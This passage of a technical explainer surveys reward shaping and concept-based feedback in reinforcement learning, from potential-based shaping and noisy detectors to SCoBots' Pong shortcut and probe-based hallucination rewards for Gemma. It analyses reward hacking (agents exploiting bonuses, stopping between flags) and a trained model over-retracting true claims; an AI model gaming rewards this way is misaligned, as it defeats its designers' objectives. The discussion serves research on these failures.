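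The same cancellation happens on every route. The agent receives a state's potential when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains in the total. Klassen derives the result for single actions:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Q′ is the value of an action with shaping, and Q is its value without shaping. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

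The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero wherever a run ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Otherwise the agent keeps shaping reward that should have been cancelled by the end of the run. If the zone contained a pit that ended the run and had a potential of 2, the agent would get a reward of 1.9 for falling into it.

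The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. According to Klassen, learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled its value under the best policy, so a good potential should roughly track progress towards the goal. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, using a potential based on the number of flags collected so far. In DoorKey, a designer could set the potential to 0.3 once the agent carries the key and 0.6 once the door is open. The agent would then gain nothing by opening and shutting the door repeatedly.

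Potential-based shaping can therefore help an agent learn a task whose reward is already right, but it doesn't suit experts who want behaviour different from what the task rewards. For example, if a robot's task reward ignores noise, no potential for "walking softly" will make soft walking the best policy. The experts would have to change the objective itself, which makes the detector's accuracy much more important.

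### Rewards from an imperfect detector

A learned detector can supply the potential, for instance as Φ(s) = 2g(s), where g(s) is the predicted probability of "near the goal". *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the potential is. False alarms can slow learning, but they cannot make a bad policy optimal.

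An ordinary bonus offers no such protection. Suppose the detector gives a distant corner a 50% probability of being near the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 2g(s) on every step. Staying in the corner forever then yields a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The experts may never have labelled a state like this, because earlier agents had no reason to stay there. With potential-based shaping, the agent would gain nothing in the long run from the same mistake.

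The guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, so experts can add labels and improve the detector as the agent learns. However, deep reinforcement learning often reuses stored experience, which may contain bonuses from an older detector. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees hold under such practices and says it is still an open question how quickly a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

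Some tasks also depend on the order of events. In OfficeWorld, a small grid world, an agent has to visit the coffee machine and then the office. Its position in the office doesn't show whether it has already fetched the coffee. A reward machine solves this by dividing the task into stages, with labelled events moving the agent from one stage to the next.

Detection errors can assign the agent to the wrong stage. Suppose the agent reaches the coffee machine on 1% of steps, and the detector catches 95% of these visits but also gives a false alarm on 5% of other steps. After one detection, the probability that the agent is really at the machine is only 16%. The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a probability for each stage and bases the shaping reward on those probabilities. It also learns the stages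 from the agent's runs, and relearns them when a run doesn't seem to fit. It performed about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines, and better than an agent that used a recurrent network as memory.

### State2Explanation

In State2Explanation, the detector matches what the agent does with a written explanation. Das and colleagues tested it on Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, and Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. A typical explanation for choosing column 4 in Connect 4 is that the move takes the centre and makes three in a row. Each set of concepts has one fixed sentence, written from an expert's template.

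One network turns the current and previous states, which together reveal the action, into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Another network does the same for the explanation. Both embeddings have the same length (16 numbers in Connect 4), so a program can measure the distance between them. Training minimises a contrastive loss, which brings matching pairs together and moves mismatched pairs apart:

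$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\lVert s_i-e_i\rVert-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Here s_i is the embedding of the state-action pair and e_i is the embedding of the explanation. The target y_i is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. At a distance of 0.3, a matching pair adds 0.09 to the sum and a mismatched pair adds 0.49.

While the agent trains, the program embeds each of its moves, finds the nearest explanation and looks up the reward for the concepts in it. These were the values for Connect 4:

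| Concept | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wins the game | 10 |
| Blocks an opponent's win | 5 |
| Takes the centre | 1 |
| Makes three in a row | 1 |
| Makes three in a row, but the opponent has blocked the fourth | 0 |
| None of these | 0 |

The detector determines when the agent is rewarded, but not by how much. Das and colleagues chose the reward values for Connect 4 by trying different settings, and took those for Lunar Lander from the game's existing reward function, which experts had written.

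The agents learned with MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it. In Connect 4, the agent with concept rewards needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent rewarded only for the result to reach a similar win rate. The detector retrieved the wrong explanation for 13.9% of moves during training, most often when the right one involved blocking a win or a blocked three in a row. Even so, the agent learned about as fast as one whose concept rewards were always correct.

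These rewards are ordinary bonuses, and Connect 4 is an unusually safe game for them. Tokens stay where they land and the board has 42 squares, so an agent can't undo a move and collect the same reward again. It could still learn to delay a win, since blocking twice and then winning gives a total reward of 20, while winning at once gives 10. The win rates suggest that this incentive did little harm, but the risk would be greater for a robot that can repeat its actions indefinitely.

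In Lunar Lander, the agent trained on concept rewards achieved about the same reward and win rate as one trained on the expert-written reward function. This is weak evidence that concept rewards help. Das and colleagues took both the concepts and their values from that function, and the detector was nearly 100% accurate, so the two agents received almost the same rewards. The result mainly shows that the detector can reproduce an existing reward function.

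The labels were also easier to get than they would be in most projects. Das and colleagues computed the concepts with rules, such as checking whether a move blocks three tokens in a row. Where such rules exist, a program can reward the agent directly, without a detector. They also took the labelled examples from an agent that already played well. For Connect 4, they used about 328,000 correct pairs of moves and explanations. Adding eight wrong explanations per move brought the total to 2.9 million examples. At five seconds per move, a person would need about 455 hours to label the correct pairs. For tasks without such rules, they suggest getting labels from crowd workers or from experts who think aloud, but they did not test how well an agent learns from those labels. Their user studies tested whether the explanations help people play.

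### Naming behaviours as the agent discovers them

In Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery, an agent explores first, and a person then says what its behaviours are (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*). The method doesn't need a task reward or an agent that already performs well. Of the reward methods here, it comes closest to having experts label what an agent has already learned.

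The agent has many skills, which share one policy π(a | s, z). The input z is a list of numbers that selects a skill, so the same body might run for one z and do a backflip for another. Training goes like this:

1. The agent explores with two rewards that need no labels. One, r_exp, is higher for movements unlike those it has already made. The other, r_div, is higher when a skill's movements are easy to tell apart from those of other skills.
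2. A person looks at short segments of behaviour, 25 steps long in the experiments, and gives each a name such as "running" or marks it as irrelevant.
3. A network called the semantic predictor learns to assign these names to new segments.
4. The agent continues training with an extra reward, r_rel, for behaviour that matches a relevant name. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

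Part of z specifies which relevant name a skill should match. This keeps the agent from turning every skill into whichever behaviour is easiest. If c_z is that name and q(c | s, a) is the predictor's score for name c, the relevance reward is

$$r_{rel}=\log\frac{\exp q(c_z\mid s,a)}{\sum_j \exp q(c_j\mid s,a)}$$

The fraction is the probability the predictor gives to the assigned name. If a skill should be running, a step with a 90% probability of running earns −0.11, and a step with a 10% probability earns −2.30. The full reward is

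$$r=r_{exp}+r_{div}+w_t\,r_{rel}$$

The weight w_t is the share of the labelling budget used so far. It is 0 before labelling starts and 0.5 when 700 of 1,400 labels have been collected. The predictor therefore has little influence early on, when it has seen few labels.

This reward is not potential-based, and should not be, because there is no task reward to preserve and the labels define what the agent should do. The drawback is that the agent learns whatever the predictor classifies as running, including odd movements that are misclassified. In later rounds of labelling, a person can notice such a movement and mark it as irrelevant.

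Labelling random segments would waste many of the labels. In the Hopper environment, which simulates a one-legged robot, only 2% of randomly chosen segments showed a relevant behaviour, or about 28 in 1,400. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore sort segments by predicted name, drop those predicted to be "irrelevant" and ask people to label equal numbers from the other groups where possible. This raised the share of relevant labels above 50% for all four simulated robots. A possible weakness is that people will rarely see a useful behaviour that the predictor wrongly classifies as irrelevant.

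### Why names may scale better than comparisons

Many systems learn from pairwise preferences, which compare two segments. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient when an agent should learn many kinds of behaviour. They assume that all relevant categories are equally common. Let p be the probability that a random segment is irrelevant, and |C| the number of categories, including "irrelevant".

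A name tells the system about a relevant behaviour whenever the segment isn't irrelevant, which happens with probability 1 − p. For a comparison, the system first picks one relevant category, such as running. In their analysis, the comparison is informative only if the first segment shows running and the second shows something else:

$$P=\frac{1-p}{|C|-1}\left(1-\frac{1-p}{|C|-1}\right)$$

If half of all segments are irrelevant, 1,400 questions would give these numbers of informative answers:

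| Relevant categories | Names | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 700 | about 153 |
| 16 | 700 | about 42 |

The number for comparisons falls roughly in proportion to the number of categories, while the number for names stays the same. The argument is sound under its own definition of an informative answer, but that definition is narrow. It excludes pairs in which only the second segment shows running, and including them would double the figures for comparisons without changing the trend. It also excludes comparisons between two examples of running, although those could teach the agent to run better. Names distinguish running from jumping, but not a smooth run from a clumsy one. They are therefore better for building a varied set of skills, while comparisons may be more useful for refining one of them.

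An experiment supports the claim about variety. An agent moved around a circular room, where the relevant behaviours were trips to 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors of the room. Agents trained on names covered the sectors fairly evenly. Agents trained with HaSD, an earlier preference-based method by the same researchers, covered them much less well when there were four or more sectors.

### Benchmark results and a 20-minute human test

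The main tests used four simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, a cheetah and the hopper. Each had four tasks, such as running or doing a backflip. The agents practised for two million steps, during which the method could use 1,400 labels. Hussonnois and colleagues tested the skills before and after another 100,000 steps of practice on each task's own reward.

After the extra practice, the probability that their method beats a rival on a randomly chosen task was clearly above 50% for all five rivals. Before that practice, the method still had an advantage over the other four, but its advantage over HaSD was too small to be statistically clear.

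The relevant behaviours were the test tasks, and a simulated annotator chose labels based on the rewards for those tasks. The methods without feedback had to find useful skills without any information about the tests, so their worse results are unsurprising. The comparison with HaSD is the most useful for judging whether names work better than preferences, because HaSD also received human-style feedback.

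Fewer labels made the untrained skills worse, but even with 40 labels the method beat ComSD, which uses no human feedback. Performance fell only slightly when 10% of the labels were wrong. When more than 50% were wrong, the skills were much worse until the agent had practised the tasks.

In a test with real people, the researchers themselves provided 400 labels for the circular room with four sectors. They worked in 12 sessions of about a minute and a half, roughly 20 minutes in total, or about three seconds per label. Each segment appeared as a still image of the agent's path, and the labeller clicked one category. Labellers could also add new category names as they went, whereas the simulated annotator chose from a fixed list.

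The human labels disagreed with the simulator's in 30% of cases, partly because people accepted paths ending just outside a sector that the simulator rejected. The resulting skills looked similar to those from simulated labels, but Hussonnois and colleagues give no score for the comparison. People who designed the system and knew the task well are likely to be faster and more consistent than other experts. For a walking robot, labellers would have to watch short videos, and the boundary between "walking" and "running" is less obvious than a line on a map. The test suggests that a budget of a few hundred labels is realistic for simple behaviours, but it provides little evidence about harder ones.

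### Labelling degrees of a concept

Some concepts are a matter of degree. The owner of a household robot may want it to walk more softly at night, but not as softly as possible. A bonus that rises with the detector's score for "soft" would keep pushing the agent towards the softest steps possible. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) instead rewards the agent for matching a chosen degree.

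Their main method starts with clips that the agent's builders have ranked by an attribute such as softness or step size. A network gives each clip τ a strength ζ(τ), and training adjusts the strengths to fit the rankings:

$$P(\tau_1\text{ is softer than }\tau_2)=\frac{e^{\zeta(\tau_1)}}{e^{\zeta(\tau_1)}+e^{\zeta(\tau_2)}}$$

For strengths of 2 and 1, this gives a 73% probability that the first clip is softer. A second network then learns a reward function that takes target strengths as input and gives more reward to behaviour closer to them. This step needs no more human labels, because the strength network's outputs show which of two clips is closer to a target.

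A user watches the agent and says whether it should show more or less of an attribute. The program keeps a range of possible targets and halves it after each answer, so four answers reduce the range to a sixteenth. Guan and colleagues tested this method on 20 target behaviours in each of four simulated environments and compared it with learning from pairwise preferences. The reported numbers of answers are averages over successful attempts.

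| Environment | Attributes: success | Attributes: answers | Preferences: success | Preferences: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Arm lifting an object | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Crawling snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not reported |
| Two-legged walker | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

The small numbers don't include the work of teaching the attributes. Learning two attributes took around 200 labelled clips and the rankings among them. If each clip counts as one label, the attribute method would need more labels than learning from preferences for the first lane-changing behaviour and fewer from the second one on. The effort could be greater, because fully ranking 200 clips by comparing pairs takes more than 1,200 comparisons per attribute. The method makes most sense when many users will adjust the same agent.

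Most failures happened near the extremes. In one case, the program raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the walker's steps did not get longer and the search got stuck. Guan and colleagues traced such failures mainly to the reward function, because the strength network still ranked extreme behaviour correctly. When they required a closer match to the target, success fell to between 55% and 80%.

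The feedback in these tests came from formulas instead of people. For softness, the formula used the robot's walking speed and how fast its feet hit the ground. Real users might disagree about what "softer" means, or change their minds after seeing the result. Guan and colleagues also tried to find attributes without labels. Their network grouped clips that looked alike but didn't put them in any meaningful order, so a user would have had no scale for requesting more or less of an attribute.

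## Inspecting an agent and correcting it through its concepts

An agent can score well by relying on a pattern that no longer holds when its surroundings change. Delfosse and colleagues found an example in Pong. Their agent chose its actions using named concepts, so they could see which one it relied on, remove that concept and retrain the agent.

### How a SCoBot picks an action

They call their agents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A SCoBot gets from the screen to an action in three stages:

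1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations from those properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector picks an action from the resulting numbers.

The final action selector is a decision tree fitted to the choices of a small neural network that learned from reward. In one state of *Skiing*, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

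The formulas need no training, so they need no concept labels. Experts instead choose the formulas and the objects they apply to. These relations matter more to a tree than to a network, because each test in a tree compares a single number with a threshold. A tree can check whether the flag is more than 15 pixels away with one test if it has the distance, but it needs many if it has only the two positions. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural versions did clearly worse in only one.

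### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the other player misses. The SCoBot won by an average of 17.2 points out of a possible 21. But when the researchers traced a typical decision through its tree, they found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay. The researchers ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide. They call this goal misalignment because following the opponent amounted to following the ball during training but might not elsewhere.

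Importance maps for ordinary deep agents had not revealed a problem, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a good player. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both deep agents and SCoBots fell to the level of random play.

The agents had never encountered an invisible opponent, so this test alone can't separate reliance on the opponent's paddle from the effect of an unfamiliar screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the game that keeps everything visible. A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still while the agent has to find the ball. Scores dropped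 here too, although a motionless opponent shouldn't make the game any harder.

To fix the problem, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. It won the normal game by an average of 17.5 points and could also play against the invisible opponent. The second result is expected, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same input whether or not the opponent is visible. The first is more informative, because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is, by hitting steep shots that are hard to catch.

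### Rewriting the objective in Kangaroo and Skiing

Deleting a concept doesn't help when the game itself rewards the wrong thing. In that case, an expert can build an extra reward from the concepts:

$$R^{\text{exp}}=\sum_i \alpha_i c_i$$

Here c_i is the value of concept i, and the weight α_i is positive to encourage something and negative to discourage it.

In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys can earn more points. Agents without guidance tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The researchers added a reward for climbing and for moving along each floor in the direction of the route. Steps the wrong way brought an equal penalty, so the agent gained nothing by walking back and forth. The guided agents achieved a level-completion score of 100%. They also scored more points than the unguided SCoBots (4,050 against 2,777),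 so the unguided agents hadn't found the best way to collect points.

*Skiing* subtracts points at every step for the time taken but gives the reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so an agent can hardly tell which turns earned it. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. Adding a second reward, for speed, solved this. The guided agents then scored −6,530, which is 83% of the way from random play (−17,098) to a human player (−4,336). Unguided SCoBots and deep agents did worse than random play.

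The extra reward can also help an agent discover the game's own reward. In Pong, a random player hits a winning shot about once every 2,230 steps. With a reward for staying level with the ball, an agent at the start of training hit one about every 820 steps. Agents trained this way didn't learn to rely on the opponent, even though nobody had deleted it.

### Scores in nine games

The table shows average game scores after 20 million frames of training. "Guided" means that the researchers deleted concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added a reward.

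| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
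| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in all nine games. In *Boxing*, this is true only of the unguided SCoBot. The guided one scored 28 points lower, perhaps because the researchers had removed the fighters' previous positions and speeds. The deep agents used for comparison were also fairly weak in some games. For example, the same kind of deep agent scored higher (13,297) on an older version of *Kangaroo*.

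Guidance also made training faster. Guided SCoBots took 7.6 hours to train on average, compared with 12.5 hours for unguided SCoBots and 10.8 for deep agents. In *Seaquest*, which has many objects, guidance cut the time from 25 hours to 9.

These results depend on an almost perfect object extractor, which reads positions from the game's memory instead of the screen. To imitate a real detector, the researchers hid 5% of objects at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels. Scores held up in every game except *Kangaroo*, but they tested only the neural action selector this way. A tree may be more fragile, since noise that changes a distance from 14 pixels to 16 would flip the result of a test with a 15-pixel threshold. Some tasks also need concepts that a list of objects doesn't include, such as the layout of the maze in *MsPacman*.

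The researchers also simulated the expert feedback, deciding what to delete and writing the rewards themselves with full knowledge of the system. It is not known whether a Pong player who had never seen a decision tree would have spotted the same problem.

Giving an agent named objects doesn't by itself prevent it from learning shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on simplified Atari games, such as a version of *Freeway* in which the cars the player must dodge have stopped. They chose simplifications because a lower score on a harder game might only mean that the game is harder. About 130 people each practised one game, played it for 15 minutes and then played its altered version. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, one of the strongest deep agents in the study, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. SCoBots had the smallest overall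 drop, at 20%. Changes of colour had little effect on their performance, but most changes to the gameplay still reduced it severely.

### Overwriting concepts during a run

An expert can also correct an agent while it acts, by overwriting the output of the concept predictor g before it reaches the action selector f.

Zabounidis and colleagues measured how much correcting an agent's concepts can help in robot games of tag. The strict bottleneck agent's concept predictor had failed on the real robots. The table shows how often this agent won when a program corrected some or all of its concepts at every step.

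| Concepts corrected | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Range, strategy and target | 4 |
| Direction and distance | 16 |
| Everything except strategy | 12 |
| All five | 19 |

Correcting four concepts gave 12 wins in 20 games, fewer than the 16 from correcting two. The researchers think that correcting the range and target made the strategy predictions worse, but with so few games, the difference could also be chance. In simulation, where the predictor was already good, correcting all the concepts raised the win rate by only 1 to 8 percentage points.

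Correction didn't help agents with a residual path, which carries unnamed information to f alongside the concepts, on the robots. They won two games without correction and none with it. Nobody can overwrite unnamed numbers, so errors in the residual path remain. But these agents also had no direction or distance concepts to correct, and the strict agent did just as badly when those two stayed uncorrected, so the experiment can't show whether the residual path caused the failure. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests that such a path doesn't have to prevent correction from working. Its image classifiers were trained to respond to later corrections, and even with an incomplete list of bird concepts, their accuracy exceeded 90% once every listed concept was correct.

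Overwriting concept values with wrong ones is useful for inspecting an agent. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced "an opponent is within range" to be true, the agents tried to tag far more often. When they forced the strategy concept to "left", the defenders moved left to intercept. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same opponent lowered their win rate. These effects are what the concepts' names suggest, which is good evidence that f uses the concepts roughly as intended.

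Ye and colleagues tested corrections by deliberately adding errors. In tasks with discrete concepts, they changed each value at random with a probability of 20%. For DoorKey's 12 concepts, this leaves all of them correct in only about 7% of states (0.8¹²). Reward fell sharply, then recovered as they restored the concepts one by one, starting with the most helpful according to a ranking from earlier test runs. An expert watching a new agent wouldn't have that ranking, so the recovery would probably be slower. Random errors may also be easier to handle than those of a real predictor, which can repeat the same mistake in every similar state.

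Raman and colleagues cut training short so that the agents would make enough mistakes to correct, then corrected a random half of the concepts. After correction, agents whose concepts came from Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS) earned more reward than those with any other selection: 87% more in MiniGrid, 40% in CartPole, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. They were already ahead before the correction, so these figures don't measure how much the correction helped. DRS-log, the version that allows for unreliable predictors, sometimes did worse after correction. It had chosen its concepts to suit the predictors' original error rates, which no longer applied.

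Pravetz measured how much each of the Go agent's 64 unnamed clusters affected its win rate by replacing the agent's moves with random ones whenever that cluster was active. For cluster C16, which was active in 15.4% of states, the win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. It fell by 7 to 9% for three other clusters and by less than 5% for each of the remaining 60. An expert with limited time to work out what the clusters mean should therefore start with C16.

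### Making a correction last

Overwriting a concept's value corrects only one action. To get 19 wins out of 20, a program had to supply up to 13 values per robot at every step, which no person could do.

A correction can have a lasting effect if someone stores it, because the state and its corrected value form a concept label like those an annotator supplies before training. The training loop of Ye and colleagues already keeps all labels from earlier rounds and retrains g on them, so corrections from live runs could be added to them. None of the three intervention experiments with reinforcement-learning agents tried this. Labels from corrections would come mostly from states where someone noticed a mistake, so it would be sensible to mix them with ordinary labels.

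Better labels don't help if g's concept values were correct but f produced a bad action from them. If the DoorKey agent correctly detects that it has the key and is facing the locked door, but still turns away, there is no concept value to correct. The expert has to give feedback on the decision instead.

### Feedback on what should matter

One way to correct an agent is to comment on its explanation, such as "you should have ignored the colour". *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) tested this on an image classifier. Pictures in one of the three classes contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube was always grey in the training pictures but could be any colour in the test pictures.

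A standard network scored over 99% on pictures with the grey cube but 70.3% on the test. The researchers then simulated a person who marked the relevant objects in each training picture, and penalised the network when its importance map highlighted something else. Test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. This makes sense because the cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so marking the cube doesn't indicate which of the two the network should use.

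They also built a model that listed each object's shape, size, colour and material, then classified the picture from that list. Its explanation scored each entry's contribution, so feedback could address colour separately from shape. Giving it the correct rules for each class as feedback raised accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3%. On a larger version with seven classes, marking regions did help the standard network (84.5% to 89.3%), about as much as concept feedback helped the concept model (91.0% to 95.0%). So concept feedback is most valuable when the right and wrong cues overlap in the image.

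A single rule for all pictures, "never use grey", takes much less work than commenting on each one. It raised accuracy on the cube-and-cylinder class from 53.0% to 83.5%. But the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. A rule that corrects one mistake can apparently cause others, so it needs testing on pictures that were classified correctly before.

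Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) brought feedback on explanations to reinforcement learning with EXPAND, a method described in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. A person watches a recording of the agent, judges actions as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter for the decision. A program stores this feedback and reuses it throughout training, so the person doesn't have to repeat it.

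The judgement changes the agent's Q-values. If the person calls an action good, training raises its value towards that of the action the agent prefers. If the agent's preferred action is bad, training pushes its value below that of the next-best one. To use the marked objects, the program makes several copies of the image with everything else blurred. The agent learns from the same judgement on these copies, and a further loss penalises it if the blurring changes its Q-values:

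$$L_I=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\bigl|Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde s_i,a)\bigr|$$

Here s̃_i is the i-th blurred copy of state s, n is the number of copies, and |A| is the number of possible actions. If blurring the scenery in a driving game changes the value of braking from 5 to 3, braking adds 2 to the inner sum. The loss is zero when the agent ignores everything the person left unmarked.

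With a simulated trainer, EXPAND learned a taxi game and Pong from about 35% less experience than methods that used only good-or-bad judgements. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it only matched the better of those methods. Another approach that directly penalised differences between the agent's importance map and the person's marks failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

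Guan and colleagues also tested EXPAND with human trainers in the driving game *Enduro*. In 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also marked objects, and 2,405 when they gave judgements alone. Marking was quick because a detector highlighted the cars and lanes automatically, and trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. The agents learned faster from the marked feedback. The test was small, with one game and three runs per method, but it is one of the few here that used real people.

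In Pong, the simulated trainer marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. This feedback trains the agent to keep attending to the opponent's paddle, the cue that Delfosse and colleagues later had to remove. EXPAND's good score in Pong therefore doesn't show that the agent tracked the ball. Feedback on explanations passes on the trainer's beliefs about the task, and here a belief that most people would find reasonable could have preserved the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle.

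### From a suspicion to a tested repair

The Pong case suggests a procedure that also works for other agents. Suppose the key happens to be in the same row as the door in every DoorKey training room.

1. **Inspect the agent.** Follow its decisions in a few dozen states, including some failures. Here, the tree sends the agent to the door's row before it has the key.
2. **Form a hypothesis that predicts a failure.** If the agent uses the door's row to find the key, it should go to the wrong place when the key is in another row.
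3. **Alter the environment.** Move the key to another row and change nothing else. The new room should be no harder for a person, or a lower score will be difficult to interpret.
4. **Edit the concepts or the reward.** In Pong, the agent could win without the opponent's position, so deleting it was safe. The DoorKey agent needs the door's row later, so it would be better to hide that concept only until the agent has the key.
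5. **Retrain.** Train an unedited agent for just as long, to check that any improvement comes from the edit and not from the extra practice.
6. **Test again.** Use the original rooms, the altered ones, and a change that played no part in choosing the edit, such as a door in a different position. The agent may have replaced one shortcut with another, in which case the expert has to go back to its decisions and look for the new one.

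## Using labelled features to train language models and robot policies

Most large language models and robot policies have no layer of named concepts that an expert could edit. Researchers can still search a network's internal activity for a feature that correlates with a concept, such as "this claim is false", and use it in reinforcement learning. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model. Researchers can use the feature as part of the reward, or to identify which tokens contributed to a good result. People do very little of the labelling at this scale.

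### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Language models sometimes make false statements, such as an invented date or citation. Training a model to avoid these hallucinations is laborious because someone has to check every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the model's own internal activity as a check that takes less work. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining neural networks. They applied their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and compared the result with the same model before training.

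They prepared the reward in four steps:

1. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. About 65% of the claims were supported, 23% were not, and the rest stayed undecided.
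3. Gemma saw each unsupported claim again and chose to keep, correct or retract it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail.
4. The researchers trained four probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activity. One finds where each claim starts and ends, one estimates the probability that the claim is false, and the other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction worked.

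So the researchers chose the concepts, and Gemini labelled the examples. People checked just over 500 examples by hand, compared with 5 million claims.

During reinforcement learning, the second probe flags any claim with at least a 70% probability of being false. Gemma then writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. An unchanged copy of Gemma checks whether each response is readable and specific, and the correction or retraction probe scores those that pass.

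| Response to a flagged claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or keeps the claim | 0 |
| Specific retraction | 0.07 to 0.62 |
| Specific correction | 0.10 to 0.95 |

Retractions earn a smaller reward than corrections because they are easier. If the probes estimate an 80% chance of success for both, the correction earns 0.80 and the retraction earns 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. The retraction reward falls further when retractions make up more than 40% of the responses, so the model can't do well by retracting everything.

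The two reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processes the new response. Training doesn't change the copy, so the model in training can't raise its reward by rearranging its own internal activity.

### What the 58% includes

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations after 360 training steps. This figure is for the trained model running with the probes that monitor it. Whenever a probe flags a claim, the system generates 32 responses, uses the reward probes to help pick one and inserts it into the answer, and the model continues from there. The researchers split the reduction into three parts. The counts of false claims below are averages over three runs on about 1,000 new questions.

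| System | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after counting claims it fixed or retracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from the model making fewer false claims after a correction appears in the text, an effect the training didn't directly target. This also happens without reinforcement learning. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model had about 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained model had about 57% fewer with one response per claim instead of 32, so training added roughly 25 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions achieved only a 39% reduction, in a single run.

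Training also made the model less likely to keep true claims that the probe flags by mistake, which happens about once per answer. The original model kept 38% of these claims, but the trained model kept almost none, because keeping a claim never earns a reward, while even a poor correction earns 0.10 if it is readable and specific. The 58% figure doesn't show this side effect separately, but it counts each wrongly challenged claim as an error, so the overall improvement is real. A user would still see the model casting doubt on correct statements. In about 3% of answers, a correction derailed the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case and then kept retracting its own sentences.

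Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so if it mistakes a false claim for a true one, the error affects both the labels and the final score. However, the model made about 63 checkable claims per answer before and after training, so it didn't improve its score by saying less. Its results on most standard tests barely changed.

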